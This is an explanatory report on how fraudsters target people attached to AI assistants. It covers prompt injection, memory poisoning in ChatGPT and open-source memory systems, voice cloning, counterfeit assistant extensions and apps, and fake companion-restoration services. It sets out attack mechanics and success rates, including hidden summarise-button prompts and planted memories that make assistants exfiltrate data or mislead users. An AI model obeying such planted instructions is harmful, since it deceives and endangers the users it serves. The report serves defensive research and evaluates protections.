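To avoid phishing, people learn to check who sent a message. This usually helps because a fraudster has to imitate the sender or break into the sender's account, and either can leave traces such as a misspelt address. In a prompt injection, the message comes from the real assistant. If the widower checks, he finds the right app, the right account, and the name and voice he chose, all of them genuine. He cannot see that one idea in the reply came from an attacker.

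One software developer told Arntz that people have learned to distrust email, but "haven't learned to distrust their AI assistant". Radware adds that the assistant can adapt the lie to the user's current task and deliver it when they expect help. Both arguments are plausible, but they come from people who sell or build software and are not measurements. In these demonstrations the researchers played the victims themselves, so their tests show what an assistant can be made to write, but not how many users would fall for it.

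The closest evidence about real users is the trial by Zhan and colleagues, but its participants had no history with the chatbots that drew personal information out of them. The widower, who does have such a history, might find it odd if his assistant suddenly told him to ring a number. He would have less reason to be suspicious if he had just asked it to check a letter about his pension and the letter contained the hidden instruction.

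### Which assistants are exposed

A companion app that reads no web pages, email or shared files gives an attacker very few places to put instructions, however attached its users are. The main remaining route is through the user, who might paste in text or share a picture that a stranger has sent. Greshake and colleagues describe how attackers could trick people into pasting hidden instructions into a chat, and they had some success steering a small model with instructions hidden in an image.

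A general-purpose assistant with web search and access to the user's email and documents gives attackers many more places to plant instructions. Kirk and colleagues found that general-purpose assistants are also what most people use for companionship. But an attacker who plants instructions on a public web page can't tell which readers are attached to their assistants. The attacker could improve the odds by choosing a site that a particular group visits, such as a forum for people with AI companions.

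Some services also let users create characters for other people to talk to. The creator writes some of the character's instructions, so they could make it deceptive without injecting anything. None of the attacks described here did this. A stranger's character would also have to win the user's affection from scratch, which makes it more like a romance fraudster's invented persona than a hijacked assistant.

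Separate conversations give users some protection. In the Bing Chat tests, the injection stopped working once the user cleared the conversation and closed the page. If the widower goes through his email with his assistant in the morning and starts a new conversation about his wife that night, any instructions injected through the email will normally be gone, unless the assistant saved them in its persistent memory.

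## False memories planted in an assistant

Memory poisoning allows hidden text in a single email to affect what the widower's assistant tells him weeks later, after he has forgotten the email.

### How an assistant stores and reuses facts

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Its memory comes from the surrounding software, which saves short notes about the user, such as the name of the widower's wife, and adds some of them to the model's input in later conversations.

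Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe this as a cycle of writing, retrieval and use. Let M be the store of notes and U the user's input, which consists of a question and any document or web page that comes with it. A writing mechanism, W, reads the input and adds new notes to the store:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

The symbol ∪ means that the new notes join the old ones. In a later conversation the user sends a new input, U′. A retrieval mechanism, R, picks notes from the enlarged store, and the model, G, writes the reply y from the new input and those notes:

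y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker controls only the document in the first input, cannot see the store, and plays no part in the later conversation. The attack works only if W stores the false note, R retrieves it, and G uses it.

In ChatGPT, the model that talks to the user also decides what to save. Other systems, such as the open-source Mem0, use a second model, which reads the exchange afterwards and decides what to save. ChatGPT retrieves every saved note each time, while other systems search for notes that resemble the user's question or have another model choose the relevant ones.

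### Rehberger's demonstrations in 2024

In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that outside content could write to ChatGPT's memory. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how. An uploaded image or a Google document that came up in a conversation could plant memories. Web pages worked only sometimes, apparently because OpenAI had begun to guard against instructions in them. Rehberger could plant dozens of false memories at once, or make ChatGPT delete all its memories.

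ChatGPT showed a short notice whenever its memory changed, and users could click it to read the new entry. OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because a planted memory affects every later conversation.

Rehberger then combined a planted memory with data theft, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A web page made ChatGPT's Mac app save an instruction to load an invisible image from his server and include the conversation in the request. The server then received everything the user typed and ChatGPT replied, even in new conversations. In September 2024 OpenAI closed the channel used to send the data out, but attackers could still plant memories through documents and web pages.

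The demonstrations showed that an outsider could gain some ability to read the user's conversations, shape the assistant's replies and delete its memories. Rehberger does not report that anyone used these methods on a real victim.

### Companies that plant recommendations

By early 2026, businesses were trying something similar on the public. In February, Microsoft reported that it had reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional memories, from 31 companies in 14 industries.

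The companies hid most of these prompts behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combines the summary request with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The most aggressive prompts tried to save whole passages of marketing copy to the assistant's memory. Free software lets any website owner add such a button.

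Unlike ordinary indirect prompt injection, this attack makes the request reach the assistant as if the user had typed it, so an assistant that correctly ignores instructions in web pages may still obey.

All the prompts came from real businesses rather than criminals. Microsoft counted attempts but does not say how many people clicked or how many memories changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time. But several prompts promoted health or financial sites, and one promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that treats a site as reliable may treat its comment section the same way, even though anyone can post there.

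A fraudster could copy the technique with few resources. The assistant would not need a reason to bring up investments, because a planted recommendation can stay in its memory until the widower asks about his pension.

### How often the whole cycle fails

Pulipaka and colleagues measured in the laboratory how often a planted memory changes an answer, which Microsoft's counts cannot show. They assembled 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document, such as a news article, court ruling or email, and a false memory to plant through it. The memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances in 500 pairs, and actions, such as sending finished files to an outside address, in the other 200.

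The researchers used one template for the hidden text, so the attacker did not have to tailor it to each document or victim. A language model had developed the template by trial and error on separate documents, writing the versions and criticising them. In every test the user asked a normal question about the document.

They tested six models. The table gives results for the 500 preference and personal memories when the assistant's own model decided what to save. The retrieval and use columns come from later conversations on a related subject, where a second model chose which notes to retrieve. The last column tracks the same false memories through saving, retrieval and use.

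| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Used once retrieved | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | Not reported |

Multiplying the three rates gives a rough estimate for the whole cycle. For GPT-5.5, this is 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%. The researchers measured 58.0% for GPT-5.5 and a range of 41.0% to 73.9% across the five models they tested through the full cycle.

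The estimate differs from the measurement because the separate rates come from different tests. To measure use, the researchers gave each model a standard set of false memories, and GPT-5.5 used 54% of them. In the test of the whole cycle, it used 61% of the memories that the second model had selected as relevant. A memory that looks relevant to one model is probably more likely to influence another. Each rate is also based on only about 100 conversations, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance.

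When the later conversation was unrelated to the false memory, success over the whole cycle fell to between 0% and 1%. This was because the second model retrieved the memory in only 3% to 8% of these conversations, and when it did, the memory usually did not help it answer. For example, a supposed love of one refrigerator brand is irrelevant to a question about train times. Even in a set-up like ChatGPT's, where the model sees every note without having to retrieve it, success in unrelated conversations was only 0% to 5%.

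Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at resisting attempts to plant false memories. In many of the tests where it stored nothing, it also told the user that the document contained a suspicious request. The other models usually ignored the request without mentioning it, so the user would not learn of the attempt. But once a false memory was in place, Claude used it more often than either GPT model.

Resistance also depended on how the deployer set up the model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers ran it with instructions and document formats like those of Claude or Gemini. The researchers reconstructed these set-ups partly from leaked prompts, so the set-ups may not match the real products exactly.

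To check whether the attack worked outside the laboratory, the researchers tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. These figures are not comparable with the rates in the table, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, but they do show that such attacks also work on live products.

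### False facts about a person's life

Some of the planted memories were about matters people discuss with a confidant, including debts, illnesses, mental health, divorce and family. One false memory was that the user was planning to leave their partner without warning.

Models were slightly more reluctant to store invented personal facts than false preferences or political opinions. Once stored, though, the invented facts influenced 40% of later conversations on average, ranging from 23% for GPT-5.5 to 54% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Only product recommendations had a slightly higher rate, at 41.5%. Half of these conversations were unrelated to the memory, so the rate in the related ones must have been considerably higher. The models often treated an invented illness or money problem as a real limit on what they could suggest. A considerate assistant should do this when the fact is true, so the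 fault is hard to remove without making the assistant less considerate.

False memories about actions were harder to plant, especially in Claude, which stored only 6.5% of them. But when an assistant with access to files and other tools retrieved one during a related task, it carried out or attempted the attacker's action in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. If the widower's assistant could send email, a false memory about where he likes his bank statements sent might lead it to send them to the attacker every month without another attack.

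### Five designs for memory

How a product organises its memory also affects how long a false memory lasts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source designs over 155 sequences of tasks, such as office work, travel booking and banking. The researchers usually added one malicious instruction to something the assistant read during the first task, then let it carry on normally and checked whether it later did what the attacker wanted.

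The table shows results with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. "Sequences affected" counts the sequences in which the assistant followed the attacker's instruction at least once after the first task. "Refined attack" means another model had repeatedly rewritten the instruction to suit that memory design.

| Design | Form of memory | Later tasks in which the instruction resurfaced | Sequences affected | With a refined attack | After a long harmless history |
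|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 90% | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 33% | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | Layers, with a core that stays in view | 65% | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | Facts picked out by a model | 57% | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original episodes | 86% | 39% | 67% | 45% |

Four of the designs stored some form of the original instruction at least about 98% of the time. Mem0 stored it in 61% of sequences, perhaps because the model that picks out facts sometimes dropped it. The designs differed more in what they retrieved. In one banking sequence that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had saved the malicious text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, which did not include the text.

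For the last column, the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. These sequences also mixed several kinds of task, so the column is not directly comparable with the others. With many more notes in memory, the malicious instruction resurfaced less often and affected fewer tasks in every design than it did in the same mixed tasks without the earlier conversations. In Letta it never affected behaviour. In Memora it affected only about 5% of later tasks, but 45% of the sequences included at least one affected task.

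An assistant can also make copies of a false memory. If it retrieves a malicious instruction and acts on it, it may save a record of what it did that includes the instruction. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five designs, and refined attacks produced more of them. A user who deletes the original entry may leave these copies behind. Poisoning also made three of the designs worse at recalling the harmless conversations, so an attack could damage the assistant's real memories of a user as well as add false ones.

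Having many harmless memories does not reliably protect an assistant against a well-made attack. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each assistant 1,000 harmless memories, including the correct answers to the test questions. Across twelve combinations of assistant software and memory system, the poisoned assistants still gave the attacker's answer or took the attacker's action 73.4% of the time, compared with 0.35% without the attack.

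Memory systems that select and reword what they save are also vulnerable. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed false memories to survive this process and have no effect until a chosen phrase came up, with success rates of up to 95%. They point out that some workplace assistants keep one memory for a whole team, so any member can plant something that affects the others. A family that shares an assistant might face the same problem, and a relative could plant a false memory without hiding it in a document.

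### Defences for memory

A deployer can add rules to the assistant's standing instructions, a method known as prompt hardening. Pulipaka and colleagues first tried a short warning not to save anything just because a document asks for it. With this warning, Gemini stopped storing planted preference and personal memories, but GPT-5.4 still stored 96.8% of them. They then used an automated search to find better wording, which produced longer rules. With these rules, none of the six models stored more than 6.2%.

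That figure was for Kimi K2.6. When the researchers developed a new version of the attack against defended assistants, Kimi stored 64.6% of the false memories. DeepSeek's rate rose from 0.4% to more than 20%, and GPT-5.5's from 1.2% to 15.2%. Claude and Gemini still stored none. The rules did little harm to normal use, since the assistants almost always saved a memory when the user directly asked them to.

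Another defence puts markers around each document to label it as untrusted, then adds a reminder not to save anything from it unless the user confirms. With this protection, Kimi and GPT-5.5 stored under 5% of false memories, even against the adapted attack. But DeepSeek stored 78.8% with the original attack, and GPT-5.4 stored 69.6%. Combining the markers with the short warning cut GPT-5.4's rate to 16.0% but left DeepSeek's at 68.2%. The best defence for one model was a poor one for another, so a deployer that changes its model has to test its protection again.

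A third approach scans documents before the assistant reads them. The best of the small models the researchers tested as scanners caught nearly every hidden instruction and raised no false alarms on harmless documents. In at least 95% of cases, it also located the hidden text accurately enough for the software to remove it and keep the rest. These results are encouraging, but the hidden instructions came from only 20 templates, and the researchers report no test against an attacker who had adapted to the scanner. Zang and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded 41% to 66% of the time against eight existing defences.

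All these defences look for instructions that come from outside. They would probably be less effective against the buttons that Microsoft found, because those put the instruction in the user's own message. Microsoft says that its assistant, Copilot, also filters known patterns and that some earlier attacks no longer work on it.

Rehberger's recommendations would cover more routes. He wants assistants to stop saving memories automatically once a conversation contains outside material, or at least to show users each change and let them refuse it. He also suggests limiting how many memories an assistant can add at once and requiring confirmation before it deletes them all. Pulipaka and colleagues did not systematically test the protections that depend most on the user, which are reviewing memories to catch false ones and correcting or deleting entries.

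### A false memory about the relationship

A false memory about the user's relationship with the assistant, such as how he likes to be comforted or whom he trusts, would be relevant to almost every conversation an attached user has, while one about a refrigerator matters only when he is shopping. Pulipaka and colleagues found that relevance largely determines whether an assistant retrieves and uses a memory, which suggests that false memories about the relationship would come up often. However, they didn't test companion apps or attached users, and they measured what models wrote, not how people responded.

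An attacker who knows nothing about the widower could still plant a false memory that fits many lonely people, such as a note that he dislikes being told to consult his family. If he later mentioned a tempting investment, the assistant might not advise him to call his daughter. The fraud itself could come by telephone or email, so the assistant would not need to ask him for anything.

The widower might not notice, because he can't easily spot advice that the assistant doesn't give. He would recognise a false statement about his own life and could correct it, perhaps taking it for an ordinary assistant mistake.

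Even frequent retrieval of a planted memory would not guarantee that it influences the user. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, people who received more hints from their assistant did not change their opinions more. A planted memory seems more useful to an attacker for swaying a single decision the user has asked for help with, such as where to move a pension, than for changing his feelings about his daughter.

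A long relationship also fills the memory with genuine notes, which may reduce the influence of the false one. That protection would be weakest in assistants that give the model every note, as ChatGPT did in these studies, because the false note does not have to compete with the others to be retrieved. The model may still give more weight to the true notes.

Deleting memories requires no persuasion. In 2024, Rehberger demonstrated an attack that could erase everything ChatGPT had saved about a user. People with strong emotional bonds to an AI especially dread losing shared memories. An attacker who only erases them can't sell them back, so this would suit someone who wants to hurt the user better than someone who wants money. An extortionist would first need a copy, for instance from stolen memory files.

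Resetting the assistant's memory, the usual remedy, could cause the same loss. Microsoft advises people who have clicked on a questionable link to consider a reset. Someone who uses the assistant as a tool would spend a few minutes explaining their preferences again, but the widower would lose the assistant's record of his wife. He might prefer to risk keeping a false entry. If the deployer recorded where each memory came from, the widower could delete all the memories that came from one email and keep the rest.

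## Cloned voices and counterfeit assistants

Prompt injection and memory poisoning work through the real assistant. An attacker can instead imitate the assistant with a cloned voice or a counterfeit, such as a fake app. The deployer's security then offers little protection, because the attacker never has to get past it.

### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning lets a computer read any text aloud in a chosen voice. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, described a method with three neural networks that still explains the main idea. The first network, the speaker encoder E, takes a few seconds of someone's speech, x, and turns it into a fixed-length list of numbers, the speaker embedding e:

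e = E(x)

The researchers trained the encoder on recordings of thousands of people to tell them apart, so the numbers reflect how a voice sounds more than what the person happened to say. The second network, S, takes the embedding and a new text, t, and produces a spectrogram, m, which is a chart of how strong each frequency should be at each moment:

m = S(t, e)

The third network, the vocoder, turns this chart into sound. The speaker doesn't have to have said any of the words in t, and the networks need no further training for a new voice.

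Developers also use embeddings to check how closely a clone resembles its original. They compare the two lists of numbers, e₁ and e₂, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction, and it falls as the voices grow less alike.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) also describes voice conversion, which keeps a speaker's words but replaces the voice. A fraudster could use it to improvise a spoken conversation with a victim instead of typing what the voice should say.

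*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) presented a model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech and starts talking about a tenth of a second after receiving text, fast enough for a telephone conversation. The model can work from an embedding alone, but it copies the speaker's rhythm and intonation better from a sample with its transcript. Anyone can download it. In November 2026, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released a model small enough to clone voices in real time on a laptop or smartphone (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*). When attackers run the software on their own devices, no company can refuse the request or notice a pattern of abuse.

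Beyond a few seconds, the quality of the sample matters more than its length. In tests for *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the clone's similarity to the original stopped improving once the sample was about four seconds long. The Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026) improved with samples of up to 20 or 30 seconds and broke down with much longer ones. It also skipped 29% to 49% of the words when the sample contained loud background noise. This is an obstacle for a fraudster whose only sample is a voicemail greeting or a video from a noisy party.

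### What listeners can and cannot hear

Researchers have asked listeners two questions about clones: whether a clone sounds like the person it copies, and whether it sounds human at all.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people living in the United States, using two recordings of each person and a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. A group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices might be synthetic. Another 300 heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated.

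In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested the first question with 1,290 listeners, using interviews with 100 American public figures and clones of their voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) tested the second question with groups of 50 British listeners. They made each clone from about four minutes of speech and removed breaths and background noise from all real and cloned clips.

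The table gives the share of "yes" answers. For the first question, listeners compared a real recording with either another real recording of the same person or a clone of that person's voice.

| Study | Question | Real recording | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Same person? | 100% (median listener) | 83% (median listener) |
| Tang and Groh | Same person? | 69% | 59% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Human? | 67% | 39% |
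| Lavan and colleagues, clones and human voices | Human? | 62% | 58% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with other AI voices added | Human? | 72% | 70% |

Both clones and real recordings did worse in *VIPBench* than in the earlier study. People sound different from one interview to the next, and listeners often thought two genuine clips of the same celebrity came from different people. Clones scored only ten points lower than genuine clips. Listeners in both studies could usually tell different people apart, so they were not answering "same" every time.

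On the second question, listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study did better than chance, but they took 39% of the clones for humans and a third of the humans for machines. Lavan and colleagues' listeners could barely tell clones from human voices. They had less trouble with generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular. In a test that mixed only generic and human voices, they judged 41% of the generic voices and 81% of the human ones to be human.

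A scam script doesn't seem to make it easier to tell AI voices from human ones. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the openings of fake calls about bank fraud, taxes and prizes, and classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly. Most of them mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with some confidence. The clips used only two human speakers and two generic AI voices, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices. In a larger body of work, however, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), people classified voices significantly better than chance.

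In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make their answers more accurate. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of the listener's age, but Sun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which older people were easier to fool.

Most of these listeners were judging strangers. Even in *VIPBench*, which used celebrities, they failed to identify the first speaker in 78% of trials. Tang and Groh cite research showing that people match familiar voices much more accurately, so the widower, who has heard the same voice every night for a year, may well notice a poor copy. He may not notice a good one, and an assistant's voice is much easier to copy than a person's.

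### Why an assistant's voice proves nothing

The voice of the widower's assistant is easier to clone than his daughter's. A fraudster needs a recording of the daughter, but can open an account with the assistant's service, pick the same voice and have it read aloud for as long as necessary. The fraudster chooses the words, and the samples have no background noise, which is the main practical obstacle to cloning a person's voice.

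Many users of an assistant also hear the same voice, because deployers typically offer a short list to choose from. A clone of a popular assistant voice would therefore be familiar to far more people than a clone of the daughter's voice, which can deceive only the few who know her. A caller who didn't know which voice the widower uses could sometimes guess correctly. The exception is a companion with its own voice, which an attacker could clone only after hearing it speak or obtaining the recording it was made from. Three of the apps that Brigham and colleagues examined let users upload recordings to create such a voice.

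The attacker may not need to clone the assistant's voice, because they can use the same account that supplies the voice samples to have the assistant speak the message in its genuine voice, if it agrees to say it.

Finally, the assistant's real voice is synthetic, so tools that detect cloned speech can't expose a false assistant. These tools look for signs that a machine produced the speech. According to Sun and colleagues, current systems tend to smooth a voice towards the average, handle accents unevenly, and miss habits such as a creaky or breathy way of speaking. These signs help to expose a false daughter, because the real daughter's voice has quirks that the clone lacks. But a detector that works perfectly will label the real assistant synthetic too. Nor can the widower identify a false assistant by noticing that a caller sounds slightly artificial, because his own assistant also sounds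 that way.

The same weaknesses may make an assistant easier to copy accurately, because its voice has fewer human irregularities for the cloning system to miss. This is an inference, since every clone in these listening studies copied a human, and none tested whether people can tell an assistant's voice from a copy of it. The closest evidence is from Barrington and colleagues, who paired clips from the same clone. For every pair, at least three-quarters of listeners judged the two clips to be the same person, so a synthetic voice can be highly consistent from one sentence to the next.

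A voice that people can recognise as artificial can still sound about as trustworthy as a human one. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners rated the generic AI voices 58 out of 100 for trustworthiness and the human voices 54. They gave these ratings before learning that any voice was synthetic, but later correctly identified most of the generic voices as AI.

### Malicious voice add-ons in 2018 and 2019

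Researchers saw a version of this problem before assistants could hold much of a conversation. Amazon's Alexa and Google's assistant ran on smart speakers, and both let outside developers publish add-ons (Amazon calls them skills) that users opened by name. A speaker without a screen could not show which program was talking, so users had to rely on what they heard.

*Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar et al., 2018) found that Alexa misheard some words in predictable ways. An attacker could give a malicious skill a name that matched the mistake, and Alexa could then open it even when the user pronounced the legitimate skill's name correctly.

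*Dangerous Skills* (Zhang et al., 2019) describes how malicious add-ons, called skills, could imitate the assistant as well as other skills. A malicious skill could say goodbye as usual, pretend to close, and go on listening. It could also pretend to hand over to another skill the user had just requested, then answer in its place. A user who believed the malicious skill had closed might then tell it things meant for another program.

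Both teams were demonstrating weaknesses and did not study users' affection for the assistant. Their attacks succeeded because users thought of the smart speaker as one character, although several companies' programs spoke through it. A user who has named that character has even less reason to ask which program is answering.

### Fake apps and browser extensions

Criminals have since built counterfeit assistants on a large scale, mostly without a voice. Many are browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser and often have permission to read every page the user opens.

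In December 2025 OX Security found two extensions in Google's Chrome store that imitated AITOPIA's legitimate sidebar for chatting with popular AI models. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* reports that the two had more than 900,000 downloads combined. They worked as advertised, but they also asked permission to collect anonymous usage data and then copied users' full conversations on the ChatGPT and DeepSeek websites. Every 30 minutes they sent these conversations to the attackers, along with the address of every open tab. If a user uninstalled one extension, it opened the store page for the other.

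One of the copies carried Google's "Featured" badge, which is supposed to mark extensions that follow recommended practices. Neither is still in the store, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*. There were fewer victims than downloads if some people installed both or refused the request for data. Even so, most people who use AI for companionship use general-purpose assistants, so the stolen conversations very probably included some intimate ones.

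A second campaign imitated the assistants themselves. Kahllon's *AiFrame* describes 30 Chrome extensions with more than 260,000 users, under names such as "Gemini AI Sidebar" and "ChatGPT Translate". They looked like separate products but shared code and sent data to the same operator. When the user opened one, a page from the operator's server covered the browser window and served as the assistant. The extensions could send that server the text of any page the user was viewing, and 15 of them also read email in Gmail.

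The assistant's whole interface came from a server, so the operator could change what it displayed or asked for at any time without submitting anything to Google for review. Kahllon does not report that the operator used this power to manipulate anyone, but it would let the operator speak as the assistant without prompt injection. In eSecurity Planet's *260K Users Exposed in AI Extension Scam*, a colleague of Kahllon's says that talking to AI "has conditioned users to share detailed information". If that is right, the operator of a counterfeit assistant can collect what users confide without having to ask for it.

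Removing such extensions has done little to stop the operator. Google took one down in February 2025, and an identical copy appeared two weeks later under a new name. The security company LayerX exposed the wider campaign a year later. SC Media's *‘AiFrame’ browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions* reports that researchers then found six more extensions from the same source, including one that posed as an app for two-factor login codes.

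Other criminals borrow an assistant's name only long enough to infect a computer. Several campaigns came to light in the second half of 2026:

- Attackers posed as Perplexity, Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot to spread infostealers, as Markovic (2026) recounts in *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware*.
- Sultan (2026), in *Fake AI Attacks Target US Firms*, reports on 1,258 samples of fake ChatGPT and Claude downloads and set-up guides that people had submitted to the security company ANY.RUN. These stole company passwords and browser sessions. The number counts submissions for analysis, so it can't be read as a number of victims.
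- Attackers registered web addresses that differ from those of popular AI services by a typing error, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Making a typo when trying to access AI*.

*A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a trick that the usual advice to check the web address would not have helped against. ChatGPT lets anyone publish a customised version of the assistant with its own name and instructions. Attackers used this feature to create "Plus 5.6", which sounded like a new official model and had a page on the real ChatGPT website. It sent visitors to a fake security check on another site, which told them to run a command on their Windows computers. The command could install malware with access to files, the screen, the webcam and the microphone.

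In all these cases the attackers exploited a popular brand. Their victims wanted a useful tool, and nothing suggests that the attackers looked for lonely people or imitated a particular user's assistant. WeLiveSecurity predicts, however, that criminals will build look-alike companion apps that hide malware or coax secrets out of users. A counterfeit of a companion brand would attract people who want a companion, but it would have trouble passing as the one they already have unless the attackers could explain why the old conversations were missing.

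### Callers, look-alike accounts and false support staff

Fraudsters and political operatives have used cloned voices for years. Sun and colleagues cite a British energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 to a caller who used a clone of its parent company's chief executive's voice. In January 2024, a political consultant paid a magician $150 for a recording that told Democratic voters in New Hampshire, in President Biden's voice, not to vote in the primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the recording went out in tens of thousands of calls.

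None of the incident reports or studies discussed here describes anyone cloning an assistant's voice to deceive an attached user. A phone call of this kind might go unrecorded, because a victim who believed it would have nothing unusual to report, and one who didn't might be too embarrassed. But fraudsters also have a good reason not to try this, since an assistant normally waits for its user to start the conversation. The widower would find a call from his assistant stranger than anything about the voice.

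The call would seem less strange if he had been told to expect it, or if his app sometimes contacts him first. The attacker could text him beforehand to announce a new telephone service. The attacker could also skip the voice and use a look-alike account on a messaging app, claiming that the assistant has moved there. The same message could be sent to thousands of people in the hope that some use the imitated assistant, much as ordinary phishing relies on some recipients having an account at the right bank. Email addresses leaked from companion apps would make such matches more likely.

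Posing as the company's support staff is even simpler, because companies do have human support staff and the user doesn't know them, so the caller has no familiar manner to imitate. A caller could tell the widower that a fault is about to erase his assistant's memory and that saving it requires the login code just sent to his phone. The caller would need neither a cloned voice nor any knowledge of his conversations with the assistant. His attachment would make the request feel urgent, as fear of losing money does in a call that claims to come from the bank. An attacker could also get the user to place the call himself, for example with a hidden instruction like the one that made Gemini display a false security warning with a telephone number.

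### Offers to restore a lost companion

An attached user whose assistant has disappeared might look for it elsewhere and find an impostor. Knox and colleagues list "vulnerability to product sunsetting", the risk that a company will discontinue the product, among the harmful traits of AI companions. The protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o suggest that many people might welcome an offer to bring a companion back.

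Such an offer can be genuine. A user can save old conversations, and a small company can give them to another language model along with instructions about the companion's name and manner. The result won't be identical, but it may be close enough to comfort someone. Luka itself restored the earlier version of Replika to some users, so people have reason to think lost companions can return.

A dishonest service could make the same offer and ask for the same things: a fee, the complete conversations and perhaps the password to the old account. The user would willingly hand over information that thieves elsewhere need malware to obtain. If the service produced a passable imitation, the attacker could also speak to the user every day as the companion. If it produced nothing, it could keep asking for payments to overcome technical difficulties, like the fraudsters in Whitty's study who offered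 to recover victims' money.

Advertising a reconstruction of a lost companion would solve two problems that make hijacking an existing account unattractive. A thief with a batch of stolen passwords can't easily tell which accounts belong to attached users, but everyone who answers the advertisement identifies themselves as attached. These users also expect a reconstruction to sound a little wrong and no longer have the original to compare it with, so they are likely to excuse mistakes that would otherwise give an impostor away.

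None of the counterfeits described above made such an offer, so this remains an inference from how attached users behave and how recovery frauds work. Even an honest service would carry risks, because it would hold intimate records of people in distress, and small companies of this kind have a poor history of protecting conversations.

### Shared history

The fake extensions needed only a familiar name and a working product. To pass as the widower's own assistant, a counterfeit would also need information from his past conversations with the real one.

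Stolen conversations can supply this. An attacker can give them to a language model and tell it to continue in the same manner, and it will pick up the pet names, the usual greeting and the habit of asking about his pills. It can mention the quarrel with his daughter as something they discussed last week. An attacker with the personality and memory files that malware copied from the OpenClaw user could skip this step, though Hudson Rock does not report that anyone used them to build a copy.

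Personal knowledge did little to make the AI in Akbulut and colleagues' study more persuasive, but a counterfeit assistant would use it to pass as the real one. People already accept this kind of evidence from each other. For example, a caller who knows what someone told a friend in private last Tuesday seems to be that friend.

If the widower grew suspicious, he might ask something only his assistant should know, such as where he and his wife spent their honeymoon. This is a good test against a caller who has only a cloned voice, but it could give the wrong answer if the caller also has the transcripts. The real assistant keeps only short notes about him and may have lost the detail, while the impostor can search the transcripts for it. It would be safer to hang up and open the assistant in his usual app, provided his assistant is still there.

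## Technical defences and how well they work

Hanging up and opening the usual app protects the widower only if nobody has broken into his account. A deployer can try to keep intruders out, help users recognise the genuine assistant, restrict what the assistant may ask for, detect fraud in progress, and repair the damage afterwards. Much of the evidence on these defences comes from banks, which have dealt with impostors longer than AI companies.

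### Protecting the account

Passkeys deal with stolen and reused passwords by replacing the password with a secret key held on the user's device. The device proves to the site that it holds the key without sending it, and does this only for the site where the user created the passkey, so a fake login page cannot collect a password or the key.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off password login and requires passkeys or physical security keys. It also shortens login sessions and alerts the user to each login. It blocks account recovery by email or text message because a thief who controls someone's inbox could use it to get into their account. OpenAI designed the setting for people at increased risk, such as journalists, elected officials and dissidents, and for anyone else who wants the strongest protection.

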